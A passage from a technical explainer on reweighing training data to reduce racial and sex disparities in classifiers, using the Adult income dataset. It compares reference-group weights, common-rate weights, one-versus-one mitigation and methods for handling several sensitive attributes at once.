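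### How the choice of reference changes the weights

Any subgroup with both labels can serve as the reference, and every pair of subgroups will have a ratio of 1 regardless of the choice. The choice changes the overall positive rate, which becomes r_R.

| Reference | Overall positive rate | Weighted high earners | Weight moved between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.6% | 8,331 | 510 |
| Black | 12.4% | 4,034 | 3,830 |
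| Asian-Pac-Islander | 26.6% | 8,650 | 809 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 11.6% | 3,769 | 4,085 |
| Other | 9.2% | 3,004 | 4,837 |

The last column measures how much the method alters the data. It sums the weight moved from one label to the other across all subgroups, which is n_a × |r_R − r_a| for subgroup a. With White as the reference, the method moves the equivalent of 510 records out of 32,561. With Other as the reference, it moves 4,837, nearly all of them White. The 7,117 high-earning White people then count as about 2,566, so the method discounts most of the file's information about high earners to match a rate based on 25 people.

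Switching from reference R to reference S multiplies the weight of every positive record by r_S / r_R and of every negative record by (1 − r_S) / (1 − r_R). For a switch from White to Other, these multipliers are 0.36 and 1.22. They are the same in all subgroups, so the choice of reference does not change the subgroups' relative weights within each label. A high-earning Black person, for example, counts 2.07 times as much as a high-earning White person under any reference. The choice does change how common the favourable label is in the weighted training data.

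This matters a great deal where the number of favourable decisions is fixed, as with the loans and university places that Kamiran and Calders had in mind. Using White or Asian-Pac-Islander as the reference would exceed the original number of positives by 6% or 10%, respectively. Using any of the other three categories would fall short of it by between about half and three fifths.

Where the overall rate is free to move, a theorem in the same paper favours a large reference. It starts from a perfect classifier, one whose predictions all match the recorded labels, and asks how much accuracy it must lose to narrow the gap between two groups. If the overall rate may change, the smallest possible loss is

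loss = (size of smaller group / total size) × reduction in the gap

The way to achieve it is to change predictions only in the smaller group, which amounts to using the larger one as the reference. If the overall rate has to stay fixed, the smallest loss is

loss = 2 × (share of one group) × (share of the other) × reduction in the gap

This is at least as large as the first loss. For White and Black people in the Adult training file, removing the whole gap by changing only Black people's predictions would take 412 changes out of 30,940 predictions, or 1.3%. Removing it while keeping the overall rate fixed would take 741 changes, or 2.4%, and lowering White people's rate to the Black rate would take 3,671, or 11.9%. Kamiran and Calders accept that high accuracy is a debatable goal if the recorded labels come from a biased process, so the theorem is a weaker argument when people are most likely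 to want reweighing.

The reference also determines whose predictions go down. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied this for the original weights, using simulated medical data in which a positive prediction means that the model has identified someone as having a condition. They express the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing shifts the predictions for group g by

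log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the rate in g

A large group largely determines the overall rate, so its own rate is close to it, and the largest downward shift goes to a small group with a high rate. In one experimental setting, 13.5% of a group that made up a fifth of the data had the condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. The smaller group's predictions shifted by −0.26, and the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, the shift was only −0.07.

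The reference subgroup's rate, r_R, replaces the overall rate in the formula, so the shift for the reference is zero. If the smaller group in that simulation were the reference, its predictions would not move, and those for the larger group would rise by 0.34 instead of about 0.08. The two groups move 0.34 closer together either way. Using the subgroup with the highest rate as the reference avoids lowering anyone's predictions, but it produces more positive predictions overall and hence more false alarms. The formula is exact only for a correctly specified logistic regression trained on plenty of data, although Ionescu and colleagues found the same general pattern with five other classifiers.

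### Reasons for choosing a reference

Little has been written about choosing a reference group for training, but people who measure disparities have long had to make a similar choice. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing classifiers, suggests using the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the measured metric, or a historically favoured group such as white people. The group with the lowest value makes sense when a positive prediction is unfavourable, such as selection for a housing inspection that may lead to a fine. When the label is favourable, the equivalent is the group with the highest rate.

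An auditor can try several reference subgroups without affecting anyone. When the reference is used to set training weights, the choice changes the classifier, so it may need a stronger justification than it would in an audit report.

**The largest subgroup** can serve as the reference because its rate is usually the most stable. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch, 2005) makes this point in guidance for US health statistics. Stability matters more for weights than for a single comparison, because any error in r_R carries over to every subgroup. In the training file, the 95% interval for the White rate is only about one percentage point wide, compared with about seven for Other. If Other were the reference, switching to the version of Adult that combines both files would raise every subgroup's target rate by more than a third. However, a subgroup's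 size doesn't make its rate a fair target. If the largest subgroup had a low rate, the method would pull higher rates down to it.

**Using the subgroup with the highest rate** as the reference never lowers the weight of a positive record. SHADAC's *Health Equity Measurement* (2023), a guide for US states from a health data centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that this choice also sets a standard at least one group has already reached. But the best-off group can change from one year or measure to the next, and it may be small. Both concerns apply to Adult. Asian-Pac-Islander has the highest rate, 26.6%, but with 1,039 people its interval runs from about 24% to 29% and includes the White rate. White would have the higher rate in roughly one of four new samples of the same size drawn from the file. A rule that automatically picks the highest rate would then switch references between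 training runs, although switching between these two categories would change the target by only about one percentage point.

SHADAC also warns that presenting Asian people as the best performers can reinforce the "model minority" myth and conceal disadvantage within the category. In 2021, Asian Americans as a whole had a lower burden of COVID-19 deaths than the general population, but in more detailed data, Chinese patients had the highest mortality of any racial or ethnic group. Adult's Asian-Pac-Islander category is broad enough to hide such differences.

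The reference can be a historically advantaged subgroup. For example, Michigan compares all groups in its Medicaid equity reports with the White population, on the grounds that White people don't face racial discrimination, so a gap between them and another group can indicate the effects of discrimination. On this view, the White rate approximates what everyone's rate would be without discrimination. This choice also keeps the reference the same across datasets, which makes results easier to compare, and it matches the default in AIF360.

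Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, dispute the convention. They examined 132 tables with a race variable in two leading social science journals and found that 92% used a reference group that included white people. Half of the tables didn't identify the reference group. They argue that the habit presents dominant groups as normal and everyone else as a deviation. They also note that many explanations of wage gaps involve advantages for the higher-paid group as well as disadvantages for the lower-paid one, which undermines the idea that a fair process would produce the White rate. If an employer with a fixed number of jobs has favoured White applicants, some of them got jobs that would otherwise have gone to others. Without discrimination the White rate would have been lower, and the employer could not hire every group at the existing rate.

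The argument from causes is therefore stronger when the favourable label is not scarce, as with a correct diagnosis, than when people compete for it. High income in the Adult dataset is an intermediate case, because one person's salary doesn't directly reduce another's, but well-paid positions are limited.

Johfre and Freese's recommendation for choosing a reference doesn't carry over to reweighing. For race, they suggest using the category with the lowest predicted value, so that the differences in a regression table are positive. In a regression, the reference affects only how the table presents the results, and a reader can recover any other comparison by subtraction. In reweighing, using the subgroup with the lowest rate of favourable labels as the reference lowers the rate for every other subgroup. Using the subgroup "Other" as the reference would lower the overall rate from 24.1% to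 9.2%, achieving parity without improving any subgroup's position.

Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, compare every group with every other, so they don't have to presume which one is unprivileged. A training method can do without a reference only if it gets the shared rate from another source. If it uses one, White is the most practical choice for Adult because it has by far the most stable rate, requires the smallest change to the data and gives nearly the same target as the highest-rate category. These reasons don't depend on regarding White people as the norm, and the same criteria might select another group elsewhere. Keppel and colleagues recommend stating the reference and the reason for choosing it. With training weights, it would also help to state the overall positive rate before and after reweighing. The four-fifths rule uses the highest rate for comparison,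 but the group with that rate doesn't have to be the reference in training.

### Subgroups with no positive records

Like the original weights, the reference method can't help a subgroup in which nobody has the favourable label, because there are no positive records to weight upwards. Whichever reference is used, the subgroup's weighted positive rate is zero, and so is the ratio of that rate to the reference's.

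Programmers often avoid division by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, but here that makes matters slightly worse. The positive weight becomes finite but applies to no records. The negative weight is still 1 − r_R, which is 0.74 with White as the reference in Adult. The subgroup would therefore lose about a quarter of its total weight, and its positive rate would remain zero. It is better for the software to leave such a subgroup unweighted and report that the method can't correct it.

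Subgroups with very few positives cause a milder form of the same problem. If Other had one high earner among its 271 members instead of 25, that person would need a weight of about 69. The ratio would be exactly 1, but the algorithm would learn about high earners in that category from only one record.

Chance alone can leave a combination of subgroup and label empty. A subgroup of 20 people drawn from a population with a 10% positive rate has a 12% probability of containing no positives. The remedies are to collect more records, merge the subgroup with another, or change labels by massaging.

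## Reweighing without a reference subgroup

The reference method requires someone to choose a subgroup and defend the choice. Two approaches avoid this. Common-rate weights bring every subgroup to the positive rate of the whole dataset in a single calculation, while one-versus-one mitigation applies a two-group method to every pair of subgroups and then combines the results. Common-rate weights are closely related to reference weights, and for some learning algorithms the choice between the two changes only how readily the classifier gives the favourable label.

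### Common-rate weights

Kamiran and Calders' formula works for any number of subgroups without modification. Each subgroup a gets two weights, r / r_a for positive records and (1 − r) / (1 − r_a) for negative ones, where r is the overall positive rate and r_a is the positive rate in subgroup a. In the Adult training file, r is 24.1%, which gives the following weights.

| Race category | Weight of high earners | Weight of others | Weighted high earners |
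|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.94 | 1.02 | 6,698 |
| Black | 1.94 | 0.87 | 752 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 0.91 | 1.03 | 250 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 2.08 | 0.86 | 75 |
| Other | 2.61 | 0.84 | 65 |
| All | | | 7,841 |

Every category now has a weighted positive rate of 24.1%, and all ten pairs have a ratio of 1. Apart from rounding, the rows add up to 7,841, the original number of high earners. The weighted count of high earners falls by 419 in the White category and by 26 in the Asian-Pac-Islander category, which offsets the gains in the other three.

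These weights are close to those with White as the reference because most records are White, which keeps the overall rate near the White rate. A high-earning Black person has a weight of 1.94 here, compared with 2.07 when White is the reference. If the five categories were equally large and had the same rates as now, the common rate would be 17.1%, and a high-earning White person would have a weight of 0.67. Larger subgroups therefore still have more influence on the target rate when there is no reference subgroup.

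One might expect the common rate, as a compromise between the subgroups, to disturb the data less than a reference does. In Adult it moves the equivalent of 889 records from one label to the other, compared with 510 for White as the reference. Bringing every subgroup to a target rate t moves a total weight of

sum over all subgroups of n_a × |t − r_a|

where n_a is the size of subgroup a. The weighted median of the subgroup rates minimises this sum. When one subgroup has more than half of all records, its rate is the weighted median, so no target moves less weight in Adult than the White rate. The common rate is the weighted mean, which minimises a different sum:

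sum over all subgroups of n_a × (t − r_a)²

This sum gives more weight to one large change in a subgroup's rate than to several small ones. Which method changes the data less therefore depends on how one measures the change.

### Software for common-rate weights

At least two open-source packages compute these weights for any number of subgroups. *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021) presents a package for the statistical language R that checks classifiers for bias and offers several ways to reduce it. Its reweighing function takes only two inputs, each person's subgroup and label. The source code of *Reweight* applies Kamiran and Calders' formula to every combination of subgroup and label, so the user doesn't have to specify a privileged subgroup. The package's auditing function does require one, as the reference for the audit.

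The code has no safeguard for a subgroup in which nobody has the favourable label. Dividing by zero in R produces infinity rather than an error, so the subgroup loses weight without warning.

The fairmodels manual page *Reweight* warns that the weights can worsen other fairness measures and affect the model's accuracy. Its example divides people into young and old, so it doesn't show how the function performs with several subgroups or very small ones.

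The original reweighing class in AIF360 needs lists of privileged and unprivileged groups, but a newer version, written to work with the Python library scikit-learn, does not. According to the AIF360 documentation, the user names one or more sensitive attributes, and the class computes a factor for each combination of subgroup and label. It then multiplies any existing record weights by these factors.

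With Adult, AIF360's default settings give different weights from those in the table. The loading function merges all non-White categories unless the user sets binary_race to False. The reweighing class uses every sensitive attribute in the dataset unless the user selects race. Adult has both race and sex, so keeping the five race categories separate without selecting race would give weights for ten combinations of race and sex.

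The loading function also combines the training and test files and drops incomplete rows. In the resulting data, 24.78% of people have high incomes, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, and the rate for Other is 12.7% instead of 9.2%. A high earner in Other would then have a weight of 1.94 instead of 2.61. To reproduce the table, a user has to select the training file and keep the incomplete rows.

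### How the two kinds of weights are related

Suppose R is the reference subgroup and r_R is its positive rate. One can write each reference weight as a common-rate weight multiplied by a second term:

r_R / r_a = (r / r_a) × (r_R / r)

(1 − r_R) / (1 − r_a) = [(1 − r) / (1 − r_a)] × [(1 − r_R) / (1 − r)]

The second term does not contain r_a, so it is the same for every subgroup, as with a switch between two references. With White as the reference, it is 1.06 for positive records and 0.98 for negative ones.

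The consequences are clearest for an ideal classifier, one that learns the exact probability of the favourable label for each combination of inputs in the weighted data. Take all the records with a particular combination, such as the same age, education and occupation. The odds of the favourable label among them are the total weight of the positive records divided by the total weight of the negative ones. Switching to reference weights multiplies the top of this fraction by r_R / r and the bottom by (1 − r_R) / (1 − r). This gives

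odds with reference weights = c × odds with common-rate weights

c = [r_R / (1 − r_R)] / [r / (1 − r)]

The multiplier c is the same for everyone, whether or not race is one of the inputs. The two sets of weights therefore rank people in the same order, and only the level of the scores differs.

A classifier normally gives the favourable label when its probability is above 0.5, which means that the odds are above 1. With reference weights, this happens when the odds under common-rate weights are above 1 / c. The equivalent cut-off for the probability under common-rate weights is

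cut-off = 1 / (1 + c)

The table gives the result for each possible reference in Adult.

| Reference | Factor for positive records | Factor for negative records | c | Cut-off under common-rate weights that matches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Black | 0.51 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
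| Other | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

Choosing White as the reference is thus equivalent to using common-rate weights and lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.48. Choosing Other is equivalent to using the same weights and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.76, so that only people with high scores get the favourable label.

If a bank lent to the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores, an ideal classifier would select the same people whichever subgroup was the reference. The reference would matter if the bank approved everyone above a fixed cut-off, or if it treated the scores as probabilities, for example to set interest rates. Even then, the bank could convert one set of scores into the other by multiplying the odds by c.

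### Why real classifiers may depart from this

Real learning algorithms estimate probabilities from limited data, usually with a simplified model, so depending on the algorithm, the choice of reference may affect more than just the cut-off.

For a basic naive Bayes classifier the result is exact, even if its probabilities are poor. The classifier starts from the overall odds of the favourable label and adjusts them for each input, according to how common that input is among positive and among negative records. Multiplying the weights of all positive records by one number, and those of all negative records by another, leaves the proportions within each group unchanged, so only the overall odds change, by a factor of c. Versions that add a small constant to each count deviate slightly from this result.

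Logistic regression models the log-odds as a constant plus contributions from the inputs. If this form is correct and there is plenty of data, changing the reference subgroup changes only the constant. Compared with common-rate weights, the constant is 0.08 higher with White as the reference and 1.14 lower with Other as the reference.

If the true relationship is more complicated, the algorithm can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on the balance between the labels. Positive records have 24% of the total weight under common-rate weights but only 9% with Other as the reference, so errors on them count less in the second case. This can change how much each input contributes, and therefore the order in which the classifier ranks people. A penalty on large coefficients, a common way to prevent overfitting, can have a similar effect.

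Decision trees can change more abruptly. Imagine a branch where, under common-rate weights, the positive and negative records each have a total weight of 100. One possible split would separate out a group containing 40 of the positive weight and nothing else. Another would separate out 45 of the negative weight. Many tree algorithms prefer the split with the lower Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the resulting groups are. A group with positive weight p and negative weight n contributes

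2 × p × n / (p + n)

The split that isolates negatives has an impurity of 71 and the one that isolates positives has 75, so the algorithm isolates the negatives. With Other as the reference, positive records lose about two thirds of their weight relative to negative ones, falling to 32 if the negative weight stays at 100. The impurities are then 40 for isolating negatives and 32 for isolating positives, so the algorithm isolates the positives instead, which can change everything further down the branch. With White as the reference, the impurities are 73 and 79, so the algorithm isolates the negatives, as it does under common-rate weights.

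The difference between the two sets of weights should therefore usually be small when c is close to 1, as it is for White, and could be considerable for Other. No published experiment seems to have measured this difference. Someone who relies on the equivalence can test it by training the classifier once with each set of weights and comparing how the two versions rank the same people.

### One-versus-one mitigation

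Reweighing equalises positive rates in the training data but isn't designed to equalise error rates. In *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, Kenji Kobayashi and Yuri Nakao of Fujitsu Laboratories wanted a procedure that would extend many existing two-group methods, including those that target error rates, to more than two subgroups. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Form every pair of subgroups and put the records of each pair in a separate dataset.
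2. Apply the two-group method to each of these datasets.
3. For each person, collect the predicted labels and probabilities from all the pairs that include the person's subgroup.
4. Combine them into a score, T = w × V + (1 − w) × P. V is the share of the predicted labels that are favourable and P is the average predicted probability. With k subgroups, w is (k − 1) / k.
5. Give the person the favourable label if T is above the threshold for their subgroup. The thresholds are those with the highest accuracy among all that keep the disparity below a limit set by the user.

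Four subgroups form six pairs. Each subgroup is in three of them, so each person gets three votes. With w = 0.75, each favourable vote adds 0.25 to the score. The average probability adds at most 0.25, so it mainly separates people with the same number of favourable votes. Someone with two favourable votes and an average probability of 0.6 has a score of 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65.

With a pre-processing method, the procedure relabels the training data, and an ordinary classifier then learns from the new labels. With in-processing and post-processing methods, the voting happens at prediction time, so the system has to know the person's subgroup then, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

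The separate thresholds matter because bringing each pair to parity does not give all pairs the same rate. Suppose the Adult race categories are reweighed in pairs. Reweighing produces weights, not labels, so one would have to train a classifier on each reweighed pair and let the classifiers vote. The four that vote on a Black person would have been trained on data with positive rates of 24.3% (Black and White), 15.9% (Black and Asian-Pac-Islander), 12.3% (Black and Amer-Indian-Eskimo) and 12.1% (Black and Other). For a White person, all four rates would be between 24.3% and 25.6%. The Black person would therefore tend to get fewer favourable votes than a White person with similar inputs, and a lower threshold for Black people would have to make up the difference.

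Kobayashi and Nakao did not test reweighing. They chose four other two-group methods:

- massaging, which changes labels in the training data;
- adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier so that its predictions reveal as little as possible about the sensitive attribute;
- reject option classification, which changes predictions close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group;
- a post-processing method that equalises error rates.

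The first three methods can target demographic parity. The experiments used 45,222 records from Adult and 6,167 from COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. People in each dataset were divided by sex and by race (white or non-white), which gave four subgroups. In Adult, the smallest subgroup was non-white women, with 2,812 records, and the largest was white men, with 27,020.

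One baseline was plain logistic regression. The others were the same four methods without the pairwise procedure, applied once for race and once for sex. Kobayashi and Nakao measured disparity as the largest difference between any subgroup's rate and the overall rate. They also used a ratio version, which is 0 at parity and approaches 1 as the rates move apart. They set the limit on disparity at 0.03 and averaged the results over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

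On Adult, plain logistic regression had a demographic parity difference of 0.28 and a ratio disparity of 0.74. With one-versus-one mitigation, all three methods had a difference of at most 0.04 and a ratio disparity of at most 0.06. On COMPAS, the worst results were 0.05 and 0.08. In every comparison, one-versus-one mitigation left less disparity than the baselines.

The method sometimes reduced accuracy. Kobayashi and Nakao measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that the classifier gets right. The clearest loss was on Adult when the goal was to equalise error rates. Balanced accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.77 for the less accurate of the two single-attribute versions and 0.82 for plain logistic regression. On COMPAS, balanced accuracy did not decline significantly. They suggest that label balance may explain the difference, since about a quarter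 of the Adult records are positive but more than half of the COMPAS records are.

In another experiment, Kobayashi and Nakao relaxed the limit on disparity for adversarial debiasing on Adult, and the difference in positive rates levelled off at 0.17. This is about halfway between the plain classifier's 0.28 and the 0.04 they achieved with the strict limit. In this case, at least, the pairwise models and the voting seem to account for roughly half of the reduction and the stricter thresholds for the rest.

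The experiments are weaker evidence for working in pairs than they look. Each baseline corrected for race or sex, not for all four subgroups together. Kobayashi and Nakao left out joint corrections because they saw no stable way to make them with conventional methods. Correcting for sex and then for race, for example, can undo the first correction. But common-rate weights can cover all four subgroups in one step. A comparison with those weights, or with a plain classifier that has a separate threshold for each subgroup, would show whether working in pairs helps.

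### The cost of working in pairs

k subgroups form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten subgroups form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Each record appears in k − 1 of the pairwise datasets, so applying the procedure to the five race categories in the Adult training file means processing 130,244 records instead of 32,561. Using common-rate weights requires only two weights per subgroup and one classifier.

Many of the pairs contain few people, which is probably a bigger problem than computing time. In the training file, the pair of Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other has only 582 people. For a person in Other, the vote from this pair counts as much as the vote from the pair of White and Other, which has 28,087 people.

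In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues raise a similar objection to fairness measures that compare groups in pairs, which they say scale poorly as the number of groups grows. They instead use mutual information, a single number that measures how much a person's subgroup reveals about the prediction and is zero only if the two are independent. Their method adds this number to the loss during training, which penalizes dependence between subgroup and prediction. It needs no reference subgroup or pairwise comparisons, but it requires changing the learning algorithm.

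One-versus-one mitigation is most attractive when someone already has a two-group method that targets error rates and wants to apply it to a few subgroups. For demographic parity alone, common-rate weights are much simpler, and there is no evidence yet that they do worse.

### A target rate or a fixed number of favourable outcomes

A reference subgroup makes the most sense when its rate is the rate every group should have. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have the same illness equally often. Doctors correctly diagnose it in 8% of one group but only 5% of the other, which has poor access to care. With the first group as the reference, the target is 8%. The common rate is 6.5% because it averages in the missed diagnoses, and common-rate weights would reduce the influence of correct diagnoses in the first group.

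The common rate also depends on each group's share of the data. If another hospital had the same two diagnosis rates but three times as many patients from the second group as from the first, its common rate would be 5.75%, while the reference rate would still be 8%.

Common-rate weights make most sense when the number of favourable outcomes is fixed. If the Adult records were loan applications and the bank could fund 7,841 of them, weights with White as the reference would imply 490 more loans than the bank could fund. Common-rate weights would keep the total at 7,841 and give every category the same approval rate. Using them doesn't require arguing that a particular subgroup's rate is the right one, but it does mean accepting the existing total, which may be just as questionable if, for example, the bank has been too cautious with all its applicants.

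With a naive Bayes classifier, or another model that estimates the probabilities well, the bank can make this decision after training. It can train with either set of weights and then set the cut-off to approve as many loans as it can fund. With a decision tree, it would be safer to decide on the target before training, because the choice can change which applicants rank highest.

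## Reweighing for several sensitive attributes at once

In the Adult data, positive rates differ by both race and sex. There are three common ways to extend reweighing to several attributes. One can reweigh for one attribute and then for the next, average the weights computed for each attribute, or treat every combination of values, such as Black women, as a separate subgroup, called a cell. Only reweighing by cell guarantees equal rates for every combination, but it needs enough records in each cell.

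### Equal rates by race and by sex, unequal rates in the cells

Suppose a bank has 400 past loan applicants, 100 in each of four cells, and approved the following numbers.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| White | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Both races | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The approval rate is 20% for each race and for each sex, yet Black men and white women are three times as likely to get a loan as Black women and white men. Reweighing by race alone or by sex alone gives every record a weight of 1, because there is no gap between the races or between the sexes to correct. Applying the two corrections in turn or averaging their weights therefore changes nothing.

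Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this problem fairness gerrymandering. In one extreme example, a classifier gives the favourable label to all Black men and all white women and to nobody else. If the four race-sex cells are equally large, the positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men. They found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

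Reweighing the four cells separately does correct the bank's data. In the cells with a 30% rate, approved applicants get a weight of 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 and refused applicants 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14. In the cells with a 10% rate, the weights are 2 and 0.89. Each cell then has 20 weighted approvals out of 100.

Parity across cells always implies parity for each attribute. Let n_ij be the total weight of people with race i and sex j, and suppose every cell has the same positive rate, t. The positive rate for race i is then

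(sum over j of n_ij × t) / (sum over j of n_ij) = t

The same calculation works for each sex and for any other group made by combining cells. The converse fails for the bank's data.

The rate for a race is a weighted average of the rates in its cells, so even if the cell rates are only roughly equal, the gap between two races can't be larger than the largest gap between cells. Small gaps between races and between sexes don't limit the gaps between cells in the same way. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, the gaps between races and between sexes are zero, but the largest gap between cells is 100 percentage points.

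### Ten cells and twenty weights in Adult

The table counts the records in the training file by sex and by all five race categories, whereas *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* uses white and non-white groups. The counts add up to the race totals given earlier. By these counts, 89% of women and 69% of men are low earners, close to the 89% and 70% in *FairTest*.

The weights come from Kamiran and Calders' formula with the cell as the subgroup, as in *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021). The target is the overall rate of 24.1%.

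| Cell | High earners | Records | Positive rate | Weight of high earners | Weight of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,089 | 19,174 | 31.8% | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| White women | 1,028 | 8,642 | 11.9% | 2.02 | 0.86 |
| Black men | 297 | 1,569 | 18.9% | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Black women | 90 | 1,555 | 5.8% | 4.16 | 0.81 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander men | 233 | 693 | 33.6% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander women | 43 | 346 | 12.4% | 1.94 | 0.87 |
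| Amer-Indian-Eskimo men | 24 | 192 | 12.5% | 1.93 | 0.87 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo women | 12 | 119 | 10.1% | 2.39 | 0.84 |
| Other men | 19 | 162 | 11.7% | 2.05 | 0.86 |
| Other women | 6 | 109 | 5.5% | 4.37 | 0.80 |

When the data are divided by both race and sex, the highest rate of high income is about six times the lowest, compared with about three times when they are divided by race alone. Reweighing by race gives all high-earning Black people a weight of 1.94, although Black men are more than three times as likely as Black women to have a high income. Reweighing by race and sex gives high-earning Black men a weight of 1.27 and high-earning Black women a weight of 4.16.

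Merging the non-White categories within each sex would repeat the problem described earlier for race. Non-White women have a combined rate of 7.1%. Reweighing them as one group to reach 24.1% would put Asian-Pac-Islander women at 37.1% and Black women at 20.3%.

The cell method also works with a reference, but the choice of reference matters more than it did for race. With White people as the reference, the weighted number of high earners rose 6%. With White men as the reference, it rises 32%, from 7,841 to 10,340, because their rate is much further above the overall rate. Common-rate weights keep the total fixed but reduce the weight of high-earning men in two cells. One of these cells, Asian-Pac-Islander men, is a small group with a high rate, and such groups lost most in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues.

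Two studies have tested cell weights on several datasets. In one of them, *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) trained four types of model on five datasets, including Adult, each with two binary sensitive attributes. They used three measures of fairness, which gave 60 comparisons. Reweighing by cell improved fairness across the cells in 90% of the comparisons. The largest difference in positive rates fell by an average of 20%. Accuracy fell by only 0.2%, the same as when they reweighed for a single attribute.

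Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on eleven datasets. Cell weights from the formula did not give a significantly better trade-off between predictive performance and demographic parity than equal weights. Weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful sets of weights, gave a better trade-off than both, but each run required training 1,000 models. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and colleagues measured the change in the gap, while Saini and colleagues scored the best combinations of performance and fairness among many models.

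### Reweighing for one attribute after another

When Chen and colleagues tested eleven fairness methods, correcting for only one attribute made outcomes less fair on the other in 57.5% of cases on average. But adding a correction for the other attribute can undermine the first, so they reweighed by cell.

Reweighing for race and then for sex can undo some or all of the race correction. If the program computes the sex weights from the unweighted data and overwrites the race weights, the whole correction is lost. A better version computes the sex weights from the data already weighted by race, then multiplies the two sets of weights. On the Adult training file, the race step brings the positive rate to 24.1% in all five racial categories. The sex step then brings the rate for men and women to 24.1%, but it moves the rate to 23.7% for White people, 26.6% for Black people and 28.2% for Amer-Indian-Eskimo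 people.

This happens because the sex step multiplies the weight of every high-earning woman by 2.12 and that of every high-earning man by 0.79. Women make up 14% of high earners in the White category, 23% in the Black category and 33% in the Amer-Indian-Eskimo category, so the step adds more weight to high earners in some categories than in others. The step would preserve race parity if the share of women among high earners were the same in every category, and the share of women among everyone else were too.

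The procedure guarantees parity only for the last attribute, and the result depends on the order of the steps, as with the pairwise loop for a single attribute. If the race step comes last, all five race categories are at 24.1%, but men are at 23.8% and women at 24.6%.

Repeating the steps can fix this. Survey statisticians use a similar procedure, called raking or iterative proportional fitting, to make a sample match the population on several attributes. *balance* (2023), a paper on a Python package for survey weights, describes adjusting the weights for one attribute, then adjusting the resulting weights for the next, and repeating until the weights settle or the program reaches a set number of rounds. For reweighing, the targets would be the numbers of positive and negative records that each race and each sex would have if its positive rate equaled the overall rate. Once the weights meet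 all these targets, both attributes are at parity.

Raking still does not guarantee balance within the cells. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) notes that raking matches the totals for each attribute but may leave interactions between attributes unbalanced. In the bank example, all the totals are already correct, so raking stops immediately and leaves the threefold difference in place.

### Averaging the weights

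The *Reweighing* page of the open-source software FairLib documents a version of the method called ReweighingWithMean, which computes weights for each sensitive attribute independently, then gives each record the mean of its weights.

Averaging guarantees parity for none of the attributes. Suppose women have a positive rate of r_w, the overall rate is r, and there is no gap between races. All the race weights are then 1, so a high-earning woman gets a weight of (1 + r / r_w) / 2. The weighted rate for women becomes

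(r_w + r) / 2

This is only halfway to the target. Adding another attribute with no gap would weaken the correction further, moving women only a third of the way.

FairLib's documentation describes attributes with two values, but one can average the weights for five race categories in the same way. In Adult, the resulting rates are 27.2% for men and 17.7% for women, and 24.7% for White people and 19.1% for Black people. The table compares the rates in each cell with those from the sequential methods. Reweighing by cell would make the rate 24.1% in every row.

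| Cell | Original rate | Race, then sex | Raking | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 31.8% | 23.8% | 24.1% | 27.6% |
| White women | 11.9% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 18.5% |
| Black men | 18.9% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% |
| Black women | 5.8% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 12.9% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander men | 33.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 28.7% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander women | 12.4% | 23.5% | 23.6% | 18.9% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo men | 12.5% | 20.1% | 16.8% | 17.3% |
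| Amer-Indian-Eskimo women | 10.1% | 40.2% | 35.3% | 21.9% |
| Other men | 11.7% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 19.0% |
| Other women | 5.5% | 31.0% | 28.8% | 14.2% |

Raking brings the six largest cells to within about one percentage point of 24.1%, but it fails for Amer-Indian-Eskimo people. Men and women in this category start with similar rates, so a correction sized for the large gap in other categories raises the women's rate far too much. That similarity may be due to chance, since only 12 of the women are high earners. Averaging produces less extreme weights, 2.07 for a high-earning Black woman instead of 4.16, but leaves Black women at little more than half the target rate.

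### Cells with few or no records

The number of cells is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, and each cell needs two weights. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 cells and 2,048 weights. Dividing the data this finely makes the weights of small groups even less stable. If the sample had included three high-earning women in Other instead of six, their weight would have been about 8.7 instead of 4.37.

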